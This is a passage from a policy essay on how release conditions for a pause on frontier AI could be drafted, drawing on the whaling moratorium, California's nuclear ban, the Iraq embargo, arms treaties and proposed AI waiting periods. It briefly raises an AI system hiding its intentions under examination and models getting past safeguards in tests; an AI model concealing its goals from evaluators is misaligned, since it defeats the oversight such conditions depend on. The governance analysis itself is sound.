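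A rule could require a company to announce any loosening of the condition a year in advance. If the company made the announcement eight months before reaching a threshold, the old condition would still apply when it got there. The rule could also prevent a looser condition from applying to any model already in training. Notice gives employees, customers and regulators time to react, but it can't stop someone who is willing to ignore them. Wisconsin's repeal took effect only after six months, but the delay didn't help opponents of the repeal because they lacked the votes.

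About 58% of the legislators who voted in each chamber supported repealing Wisconsin's mining law, so a 60% supermajority requirement would narrowly have saved it. But the 1998 legislature could not have imposed that requirement by ordinary law, because one legislature generally can't bind the next. Each has the same power to make law, so a later majority could have repealed the 60% rule along with the mining law. If legislatures could bind their successors, a party that briefly held power could protect its policies from voters indefinitely.

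A legislature can override a condition in an ordinary law by passing another, as Britain's Parliament did in 2019. A 2011 law required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an early election. When the government failed to get enough votes, it introduced a short bill that needed only a simple majority, and the election went ahead. The Senate's proposed halt on data centres has the same weakness, because a later Congress could repeal it in one sentence without enacting any of the safeguards the bill requires. A constitutional amendment could prevent this, but in the United States it would need the approval of 38 states, and correcting a mistake in it would be just as hard.

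An ordinary law makes a condition more stable than a company policy does, because changing the law requires public votes by people outside the company. But a law that only enforces a company's own framework adds much less stability. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their published frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks and can revise them.

A treaty could make its condition easier to tighten than to loosen. With ten parties, for example, tightening might take six votes and loosening eight. This guards against lifting the pause too early, but it also lets opponents of AI keep the condition permanently out of reach by adding a requirement whenever developers come close. One solution is for any tightening to lapse after a year unless eight parties confirm it. The parties would also need somebody to decide which changes count as loosening. For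 example, Anthropic's move from fixed tests to a general argument could have made its policy stricter or weaker, depending on who judged the argument.

A government can't rewrite a treaty without the agreement of other parties, although it may be able to withdraw. In the United States, Congress can pass a later law that overrides a treaty in American courts, but the country would then be violating the treaty. If every change needs unanimous consent, one government can block a necessary correction or demand something in return.

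The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, makes some changes easier than others. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment binds every party after six months. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

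An AI treaty could similarly put the purpose of the pause, the criterion and the choice of assessor in its main text, and the detailed tests in an annex. The parties could then use a two-thirds vote, on the assessor's advice, to replace an outdated jailbreak test. They would need a full amendment to change the criterion from "developers can control these systems" to "developers have published a safety plan".

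## Attainability: whether the condition can ever be met

Making a release condition hard to rewrite does harm if nobody can ever meet it. A condition is attainable if people could meet it through work that the pause permits, assuming the danger can be dealt with at all. A condition should stay unmet for fifty years if AI stays dangerous that long, but it is defective if the danger has passed and there is still no way to meet it.

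A condition can be unattainable for three reasons:

- Nothing could satisfy the criterion. A treaty might demand proof that no future AI system will ever contribute to a death, but nobody could prove that even of pocket calculators.
- The pause forbids the necessary work. A treaty might cap training at 10²⁴ operations until researchers have shown that they can control systems trained with 10²⁶. Nobody would be allowed to build the systems they need to study.
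- Meeting the criterion depends on someone with no reason to act. One country might pause until a rival adopts the same rules, when the rival is gaining from the pause.

An unattainable condition also makes waiting less informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers can make advanced AI safe within 20 years, and that if they do, there is a 90% chance that the condition is met by then. If it is still unmet after 20 years, the chance that they succeeded falls to 9%, which is a strong reason to continue the pause. But if obstacles unrelated to safety cut the chance of meeting the condition from 90% to 10%, the chance that they succeeded falls only to 47%, so people will have learned almost nothing from waiting.

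### The argument that a temporary pause would not end

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause on AI would probably be extended again and again. He put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would impose restrictions that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and had no predictable end. His argument has three main premises:

1. Nobody can prove to doubters that a new AI system is safe, because it might hide its intentions even under close examination.
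2. People with other motives, such as fear of losing their jobs or a liking for the status quo, will defend the ban once it exists.
3. Computer hardware will improve during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do. The longer the pause lasts, the larger the jump and the more reluctant people will be to risk it.

Barnett doubted that companies could prove safety within decades, or perhaps centuries. That is a good objection to a condition that requires proof, but a condition can require less. Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again without proving that it would never crash, and without persuading everyone who distrusted it. A treaty could similarly require an assessor's finding that the risk is below a stated level. Barnett could reply that the level for superintelligence would have to be so low that meeting it would be nearly as hard as proving safety. METR's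 doubts about Anthropic's evidence on existing models lend him some support. His objection therefore doesn't rule out every possible condition, but a strict one may well stay out of reach for years.

The worry about hardware is easier to answer. If chips keep doubling in performance for their price every two and a half years, the same money will buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, so ending a cap all at once could cause a jump in AI capabilities. A cap limits the number of operations however little they cost, so raising it in steps would prevent cheaper hardware from causing such a jump, though better algorithms still could.

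Barnett also cited past pauses. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research (combining genes from different organisms), and the U.S. government later lifted a 2014 pause on funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous. As examples of pauses that lasted, he listed bans on human cloning, the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, and the three-month moratorium on nuclear power that Germany declared after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which became part of a complete phase-out. A handful of well-known cases can show that both outcomes happen, but not which is more common. Two of his examples also fit the argument poorly. The halt to nuclear tests broke down in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground. Germany's phase-out happened because parliament passed a new law, not because a condition for lifting the moratorium went unmet.

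Barnett thought that sustaining an indefinite pause would probably require something like a world government, because any country that broke away could become enormously rich. If he is right, a pause with an unattainable condition might be more likely to collapse than to last.

### PauseAI's answer

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a pause of "indeterminate length". It accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that a pause could last too long, and says advocates can reduce this risk by stating clearly when development should resume. A clear condition makes it harder to prolong a pause for unrelated reasons. If the condition concerns safety, someone who wants to keep the pause to protect jobs must either argue about safety or openly ask for a new condition.

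A clear condition can still be impossible to meet. PauseAI says that development should resume when it becomes possible to build "provably safe AI", the standard that Barnett thinks nobody can reach. On the same page, it also asks for a broad consensus, both technical and democratic, that people know how to develop advanced AI safely. Either condition could be met without the other. Experts might reach a consensus without a proof, or the public might reject a system that mathematicians had proved safe.

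PauseAI also proposes exceptions for approved training runs, so that the pause does not prevent safety research on larger systems. But PauseAI would approve runs only "if we can assure their safety", and the purpose of the runs is to learn how to assure safety. A treaty could avoid this circularity by requiring less evidence of safety for an experiment than for a release. For example, it might permit one run at three times the cap in an isolated data centre and forbid anyone to deploy the resulting model. Scher and colleagues would object that at some level of capability even the experiment becomes too dangerous.

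If nobody ever learns to build safe AI, PauseAI thinks the pause should continue. David Manheim took much the same view of limits on dangerous types of system. This position is consistent, since lifting a pause because people are tired of waiting is a false release if the danger remains. Barnett replies that a pause does more harm over time, as people go without the wealth and medicine that AI could provide, while each extra year of research achieves less. The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, which the wording of a condition can't settle. Drafters can still ask supporters of an indefinite pause to describe a result that would change their minds, because if no result would, they are proposing a permanent ban.

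### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The vote was 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to a hearing of the U.S. Congress (1982). The California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010) quotes the clause, which said the limits would be "kept under review, based upon the best scientific advice". The commission would assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 at the latest and consider setting other limits.

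The clause therefore provided for an assessment and a discussion, but it did not specify what finding would allow whaling to resume. The members also had different reasons for stopping. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* mentions both scientific uncertainty about safe catches and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Better science could remove the uncertainty, but a government that thought killing whales was wrong would still oppose whaling.

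The commission's scientists spent over eight years on a method for calculating safe catches, the Revised Management Procedure. It would forbid catches from any population below 54% of its natural size and set quotas that let populations grow to more than 70%. The scientific committee backed it unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto. The British biologist Philip Hammond then resigned as the committee's chair but remained a member. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said the commission's reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what the committee was for if the commission treated its advice with contempt.

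Peter Taylor, a scientist who replied to Hammond in a letter to the newspaper, thought adopting the procedure would have been just as political as rejecting it. He added in *Politics and science in the whaling debate* that outside scientists found the procedure almost impossible to understand, and that nobody beyond the committee had yet established that it worked. An AI assessor could face the same complaint if it approved a safety method that only a few specialists understood.

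The commission accepted the procedure in May 1994, and *Whales for missiles* (1994), an article in the newspaper Animal People, suggested that the moratorium might end within a year. But the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred using the procedure until members had also agreed on inspections, ways to keep total catches within the limits, and writing the whole scheme into the commission's rules. Members had good reason to want inspections, because the commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including those of blue whales. Hammond had said that adopting the procedure would not commit anyone to ending the moratorium, and that debates about observers and humane killing would have to come first.

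Those debates lasted twelve years. Members argued about how many observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, who would pay, and whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed. In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a compromise that would have allowed whaling only in national waters for an initial period of perhaps five years. Some governments thought the controls were too weak. Others objected to any link between finishing the inspection scheme and lifting the moratorium, so for them no version of the scheme could have met the condition.

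Changing whaling catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes. In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have ended the moratorium, but it lost by 23 votes to 29 and needed 39 to pass. The following year, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", as *Another close call whaling moratorium* reports, but a bare majority could not lift it. The working group on the scheme reported the same year that its talks were at an impasse.

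Some countries that wanted to hunt whales did so anyway. Norway was exempt from the moratorium because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Japan left in 2019. In its withdrawal statement, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest* (2018), Japan complained that the commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, though it was obliged to do so by 1990. Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic when it left, and Japan (2020) told the scientific committee that it would set catches in its own waters using the Revised Management Procedure. After leaving the commission, Japan thus used the method that the scientists had designed for ending the moratorium.

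In *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that opposes whaling, counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986 and credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several species. The commission's aims have moved further from whaling since the moratorium began. In 2018 it adopted a declaration that, according to *Japan's decision to leave the IWC* (2018) by Defra, Britain's environment ministry, puts conservation at the heart of its work "without the need for commercial or scientific whaling". At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, five countries sponsored a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, but Kessler (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that it was withdrawn on the last day.

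Barnett's argument fits this case well in one respect, because a majority that opposed whaling for other reasons kept the moratorium after the scientists had finished their main task. But the moratorium restrained fewer and fewer of the countries that wanted to hunt. A similar outcome would be much worse for AI, because a single country outside the treaty could endanger everyone.

### California's wait for a federal solution

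California has barred new nuclear power plants since 1976. Under section 25524.2 of the Public Resources Code, the state's Energy Commission may approve one only after finding that the federal government has approved a demonstrated method of permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, and either house then has 100 legislative days to send the finding back. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, the federal government must also have approved a technology for reprocessing spent fuel.

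This condition is well drafted in several ways. It names an assessor, sets out how the legislature can object, and requires any objection to include reasons and guidance. It is also easier to meet than people often suppose, because the law does not require disposal facilities to be available when the commission makes its finding. Disposal also seems possible in principle, since Finland has built a deep repository for its own spent fuel.

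California can't meet the condition by its own efforts. The federal government must act, and allowing reactors in California gives it little extra reason to do so. It already had stronger reasons, because it has paid utilities billions of dollars in damages for failing to collect their spent fuel. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan for decades and the Obama administration abandoned it. Fifty years after the law passed, the head of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, which supports the ban, said the country was "no closer" to a responsible solution (Sierra Daily News, *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*).

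Most recent pressure to allow reactors has come from people who want to change the law without meeting its condition. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that state lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel than about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. In February 2026, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill, AB 2647, to exempt reactor designs that the federal government has licensed since 2005. After a committee blocked a similar exemption for small reactors in April, she replaced the exemption in her bill with a study.

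Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill for the study on 30 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026). State agencies may now evaluate nuclear power "notwithstanding the conditional prohibitions" on new plants (final text, published by GovBuddy), but those prohibitions remain in force.

The ban's defenders also now give reasons other than waste. In *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, written for the Sierra Club, Christie (2026) complains that the exemption bills barely addressed waste, but also argues that new reactors would be expensive, unproven and unnecessary now that solar power and batteries have improved. Those may be good reasons to ban reactors, but they differ from the reason in the statute, and even a perfect waste repository would not address them.

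Bans of this kind sometimes end. According to Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), five states have lifted prohibitions on new reactors in the past decade, while 11 still restrict them. The federal government had not solved the waste problem, so any of those five that had been waiting for a solution lifted their bans without one. A legislature that repeals an unattainable condition also gives up the protection it provided.

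### People who want the pause kept

Opponents of release can capture the process to delay it, just as supporters can capture it to secure an early release. Opponents can add requirements, ask for one more study, fill the assessor's board with people who would never approve anything, or assemble a minority large enough to block a vote. Some of them may benefit from the pause. A company that sells the best model under the cap would face new competition if the cap rose, and an inspectorate set up to enforce the pause might have to dismiss its staff when the pause ended.

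It is hard to tell whether a government that opposes lifting a pause honestly doubts that the condition has been met or wants the pause to continue for another reason. In the whaling dispute, some governments rejected any link between inspections and lifting the moratorium. If the moratorium was meant only to protect whale stocks, they were departing from its purpose. If it was also meant to express opposition to whaling, they were keeping to it. The 1982 clause does not settle which purpose was intended. A statement of purpose in an AI treaty would give both sides a text to appeal to, and anyone who wanted to continue the pause for another reason could propose a new restriction and try to win a vote on it.

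A treaty could make obstruction harder by requiring objectors to say which part of the criterion remained unmet and what evidence would meet it. It could also guarantee the assessor's staff several years of employment after the pause ended, so that they would not lose their jobs by approving its end.

These defenders may be weaker than the whaling and nuclear power examples suggest. Only a few countries still wanted to hunt whales commercially by 1982, and Insurance Journal quotes Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close California's last nuclear plant, as saying that no utility in the state has had "the slightest interest" in building more. AI developers, by contrast, are among the richest companies in the world and would spend heavily to end a pause. Pressure for a false release might therefore outweigh any opposition to it, especially in the early years.

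### Seven requirements at once

The U.S. Senate's data centre bill, S. 4214, shows how a condition can become harder to meet as its authors add to it. Construction would stop until Congress had passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, through policies to prevent job losses and spread the wealth;
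- new data centres don't raise consumers' electricity or utility bills;
- they don't worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidy;
- they create union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of the laws must also expressly end the halt.

If each of the seven requirements independently has an 80% chance of becoming law within ten years, Congress has a 51% chance of passing any particular three and a 21% chance of passing all seven. For the whole list to have an 80% chance, each requirement would need a chance of about 97%.

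In practice, the chances would not be independent. If one party won a large majority and put everything in a single package, the overall chance could be close to 80%. But it could be below 21% if legislators who support one requirement tend to oppose another. For example, a senator might favour federal approval of AI products but reject any bill with union labour rules. In the extreme case, every plausible Congress would pass most of the list but reject one item, a different one each time. Each requirement could then have an 80% chance by itself while the full list had no chance.

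The sponsors have a reasonable case for demanding the safeguards together. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Senator Sanders says Congress is "way behind" in understanding AI, and the announcement presents the halt as a way to let democracy catch up. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal law for harms as different as surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. If all these harms come from one failure to regulate, fixing only one would be a poor reason to lift the halt.

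A joint list also has a bargaining advantage, though the sponsors don't mention it. Suppose AI companies would accept product approval to start building again, but would fight any plan to share their wealth. If product approval alone ended the halt, supporters of wealth sharing would lose their leverage once it passed. Under the joint condition, companies that want to build have a reason to support every item. But the list also lets people who want no data centres at all prolong the halt by blocking any one of its seven items.

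Since a later Congress could repeal the halt, the full list of conditions is more a political demand than a legal barrier, and it works only while companies think repeal would be harder than compliance. If they came to believe they could never meet the conditions, they would stop negotiating over safeguards and lobby for repeal, as mining companies did in Wisconsin.

The bill has a second release condition that is harder to meet. It would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those seven. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents the ban as a way to stop a global race, but a foreign government could adopt the strictest AI safety law in the world and still be refused chips because it subsidised data centres or had no comparable rules on union labour. The clause that ends the construction halt does not end the export ban, so the ban would continue after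 American companies had started building again.

Congress could keep all seven demands and still make the pause easier to lift by separating them. Five concern individual data centres, so a company could meet those site by site. Once Congress had passed the law on product approval, a project that brought its own clean power, took no subsidy, hired union workers and won a local vote could go ahead while others waited. The law on sharing AI's gains could govern a later step, such as lifting a limit on the total number of new sites. Supporters of wealth sharing would keep some leverage, and failure on one demand would no longer hold up everything else.

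## Defaults, deadlines and withdrawal

If Congress passed the Senate's data centre bill but none of the laws the bill calls for, construction would stay halted by default, whether or not AI was still dangerous. The default often matters more than the criterion for lifting a pause, because governments can argue for years about whether developers have met the criterion, and the default applies in the meantime. Anyone who likes the default only has to prevent a decision, which is usually easier than winning the argument.

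### Who has to act

A pause can last until someone lifts it, lapse unless someone renews it, or lapse unless an assessor objects.

| Default | Who can keep the pause | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts until lifted | Anyone who can block a vote to lift it | Only a group large enough to win that vote |
| Lapses unless renewed | Only a group large enough to renew it | Anyone who can block the renewal |
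| Lapses unless an assessor objects | The assessor | Anyone who can stop the assessor from objecting |

If five governments each hold a veto and each have an independent 80% chance of voting yes on any proposal, a proposal has a 33% chance of passing, whether it is to lift the pause or to renew it. The same governments, applying the same criterion, would therefore probably keep a pause that lasts until they vote to lift it, but let it lapse if it needs a vote to renew it.

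American drug trials use the no-objection default. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration, and may start 30 days later unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This prevents an overworked agency from delaying research just by failing to reply. But an assessor may be silent because it has no money, no quorum or no access to the evidence. The U.S. government shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, so a 30-day period for objecting to an AI system could have passed while the assessor's staff were off work. A treaty that used this default should suspend the countdown whenever the assessor can't work, and start it only once the developer has handed over everything the assessor asked for.

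### The reverse veto over Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo with no end date on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the war, Resolution 687 set out how the embargo might end. The Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every 60 days, based on the government's conduct, including its compliance with "all relevant resolutions". The ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, had a narrower condition and would end once the Council had approved a compensation programme and agreed that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations.

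That clause required the Council to agree, even though it looked automatic. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995) describes the result as a reverse veto, in which the embargo could change only if all five permanent members decided that Iraq had met the resolution's objectives "as defined by each of them".

By early 1995, Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the condition for lifting the oil embargo. Russia and France also had commercial reasons to want it lifted. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq first comply with every relevant resolution. Some Council members thought these included a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own people, which had no precise criteria. American officials also doubted that the Iraqi government could survive if it stopped repressing civilians, so they were demanding something they did not expect it to do.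 MERIP reports that Washington wanted to keep the sanctions even if that meant obviously "moving the goalposts".

Both sides cited the chief UN weapons inspector, Rolf Ekeus. He had said that monitoring was in place, but he doubted Iraq's answers about its past chemical and biological programmes. Later that year, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons.

The Council ended the trade embargo in May 2003, after the United States and Britain had overthrown Iraq's government. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and largely abandoned its biological programme by 1996. Judged by the condition on oil, the embargo probably lasted several years too long, although Iraq's obstruction of inspectors made this hard to see at the time.

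The embargo stayed in place whenever a review ended in disagreement, so the regular reviews did not weaken the veto. The whaling moratorium had the same flaw, and its zero catch limits stayed in force after the review that members had promised to carry out by 1990.

The Council used the opposite default for the scheme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. That scheme lapsed unless the Council renewed it, usually every six months. In December 1999, while members were negotiating over a new inspection system, they renewed it for just one week. The following May, the Council imposed a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, and let it lapse when the term ended.

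A similar time limit on the Iraq embargo would have removed the American veto over ending it, but it would have let Russia end the embargo alone by vetoing a renewal. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice. Finke assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A country that is behind may want a cap to last, because it can catch up while the cap holds the leader back. It can prolong a cap that lasts until every party agrees to lift it, whereas the leader can end one that lapses without unanimous renewal.

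### Fixed periods

A fixed period is easy to verify, and Finke suggests that it could serve as a stopgap while the parties work out a better condition. But everyone can prepare for the day it ends, as the world's navies did in the 1930s.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and stopped most construction of them for ten years. A second treaty extended the halt for the three largest navies, and both treaties' battleship limits expired on 31 December 1936. Britain had ordered two battleships in the summer of 1936, and shipyards laid their keels on 1 January 1937. Japan had started design work in 1934 on what became the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons. Neither country had to break the construction limits to do this, because planning a ship was legal.

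AI developers could do much the same. A cap on training runs doesn't stop a company from buying chips, collecting data or testing new algorithms on small models. Finke notes that a treaty might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce.

Governments may also fail to replace an agreement before it expires. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments extended it just before the deadline in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, so its limits ended without anyone having to show that the weapons had become less dangerous.

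### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a much shorter fixed period that would apply repeatedly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but argues that AI companies need to slow down. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

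The wait would end by itself unless the agency acted, so this is close to a no-objection default. Its value depends on what people do during those days. Under the essay's proposal, as quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check the company's safeguards. The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these measures but expects disputes over such decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature.

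The rules also have to define when the clock starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting it when a developer files a digital fingerprint of an exact model version with an auditor. The developer would then wait a set number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and the fingerprint prevents them from starting the clock with an early version and then using a stronger one. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise towards 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together or when a model works on a task for a long time. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

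Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and treats the gap as a sign of investor pressure to release new models. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That delay has a release condition of sorts, but Anthropic both assesses whether the condition is met and decides whether to proceed.

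Critics think these waits are too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Two estimates of the effect come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development:

| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
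|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | 37 days to superintelligence |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |

The delays to superintelligence are longer than the waits because each new generation of models has to wait. They are still modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had earlier hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The estimates share a model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Lifland also stresses that his own estimates are very uncertain.

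A waiting period could still be useful if it reliably gave testers time to find a serious fault. But if it can end before testers have finished, a company could use the model without anyone having judged it safe.

### Deadlines for writing the rules

The United States has twice paused funding for risky virus research until officials produced new rules. In October 2014 the government stopped funding new experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or help them spread through the air between mammals. It asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. In January 2017 the White House published guidance that let an agency resume funding once it had a suitable process for reviewing proposals. The Department of Health and Human Services issued its review framework on 19 December 2017, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same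 day.

The pause had lasted just over three years, and officials could meet the condition for lifting it by their own efforts. They had to show that a panel would examine the most worrying proposals before the government paid for them, but not that the experiments had become safer. The panel examined only a handful of projects in its first years, and critics complained that funding officials were sending it too few.

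In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, at least until the White House science office replaced the existing policy. He gave the office 120 days, but the deadline of 2 September 2025 passed without a new policy.

The order did not end the suspension on that date, so missing the deadline prolonged it. The officials lost nothing by being late, and the scientists waiting for the rules had no way to speed them up. An AI pause that ends "when the regulator issues its rules, within one year" would create the same problem. Letting the pause lapse after a year would be worse if AI was still dangerous, because anyone who wanted it to end could delay the rules. A better fallback would have an independent body write temporary rules if the regulator missed the deadline, and keep the pause until those rules were in force.

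### Leaving before the condition is met

A government that can't win a vote to lift a pause may still be able to leave the treaty. Finke argues that governments will want this option because their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change faster than their views on most subjects. A government with no lawful exit is also more likely to break the rules.

States can sometimes leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal if the other parties consent, if the parties intended to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also be a ground for leaving, and Finke thinks the sudden rise of a strong AI developer outside the treaty might qualify.

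| Treaty | Notice | Reason the state must give | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | None | Japan |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty (1968) | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, though others dispute it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | Extraordinary events | United States |
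| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year, after the first three years | None | United States, twice |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons (2017) | One year, or longer if the state is in an armed conflict | Extraordinary events | Nobody |

Finke gives the notice period for leaving the non-proliferation treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three. Finke also places Japan's notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty at the end of a 24-year period. Japan gave notice in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing. Under the treaty's terms, Japan's notice ended the agreement for all five parties two years later.

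The "extraordinary events" must relate to the treaty's subject and have jeopardised the country's "supreme interests", but the government that wants to leave decides whether they meet this test. The United States gave notice under the missile-defence treaty in December 2001 and left the following June. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. Russia disagreed with the decision but could not block it.

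North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that only one day of the old notice remained. Many governments have never accepted this claim. The dispute over whether North Korea had left properly did little to restrain it, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

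Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice of withdrawal. The concern is that a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, could buy enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If members had to give much longer notice, the outsider might catch up before they were free to respond. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. The recommendation assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent such a build-up, and that data centres don't become quicker to build. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

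The countries that stay would want a longer notice period. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, in under six hours. A country that prepared in advance could exceed the cap on its first day outside the treaty, so the notice period may be the remaining countries' only chance to negotiate or prepare. A treaty could make a four-month notice period more useful to them by keeping inspectors in the departing country's data centres until the last day and requiring that country to declare any large training runs it has planned.

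### Raising the cap in steps

Governments have less reason to leave a treaty if it lets them build somewhat larger systems while it remains in force. With one increase a year, a treaty could raise its cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations in three years by tenfold steps, or in about ten years by doublings. But if better algorithms were already doubling training efficiency every year, the parties would get the equivalent of a yearly doubling of the cap without raising it.

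The waiting time is useful only if someone learns from it. Before each step, the assessor could publish predictions about the next models, such as how often they will disobey instructions in tests or how long skilled attackers will need to get past their safeguards. Developers would train models up to the new cap, and the assessor would compare the results with the predictions. Large prediction errors would be a reason to stop, even if the models seemed safe, because they would show that researchers did not understand what the extra compute had done. Inspectors could also check whether they would have noticed a training run above the new cap.

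Small steps give little protection if the hardest alignment problems appear only at advanced capability levels, as Scher and colleagues expect, because all the observations before then would be reassuring. Some harms, such as gradual job loss, may also take longer to appear than the time between steps.

The parties could make each increase provisional, so that the cap returned to its old level after 18 months unless the assessor confirmed the new one. The Iran deal's snapback shows that negotiators can agree in advance on how to restore restrictions. But lowering a cap stops only new training runs. Models that are already trained will still exist, and anyone with their weights can copy and modify them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them online, after which no treaty could have retrieved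 every copy.

Knowledge is just as hard to take back. If researchers working under a higher compute cap discover a method that needs only a tenth of the compute, returning to a cap ten times lower will no longer prevent anyone from building the same systems.

A treaty could therefore start by lifting the restrictions that are easiest to reimpose. It might let developers train a larger model at a monitored site, then use it internally, then offer it to customers from their own servers, and only much later publish the weights. If a fault emerges, a developer can cut off customers' access to a model on its own servers, but this becomes harder with time because hospitals and businesses that depend on the model will resist losing it.

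### Stored-up compute

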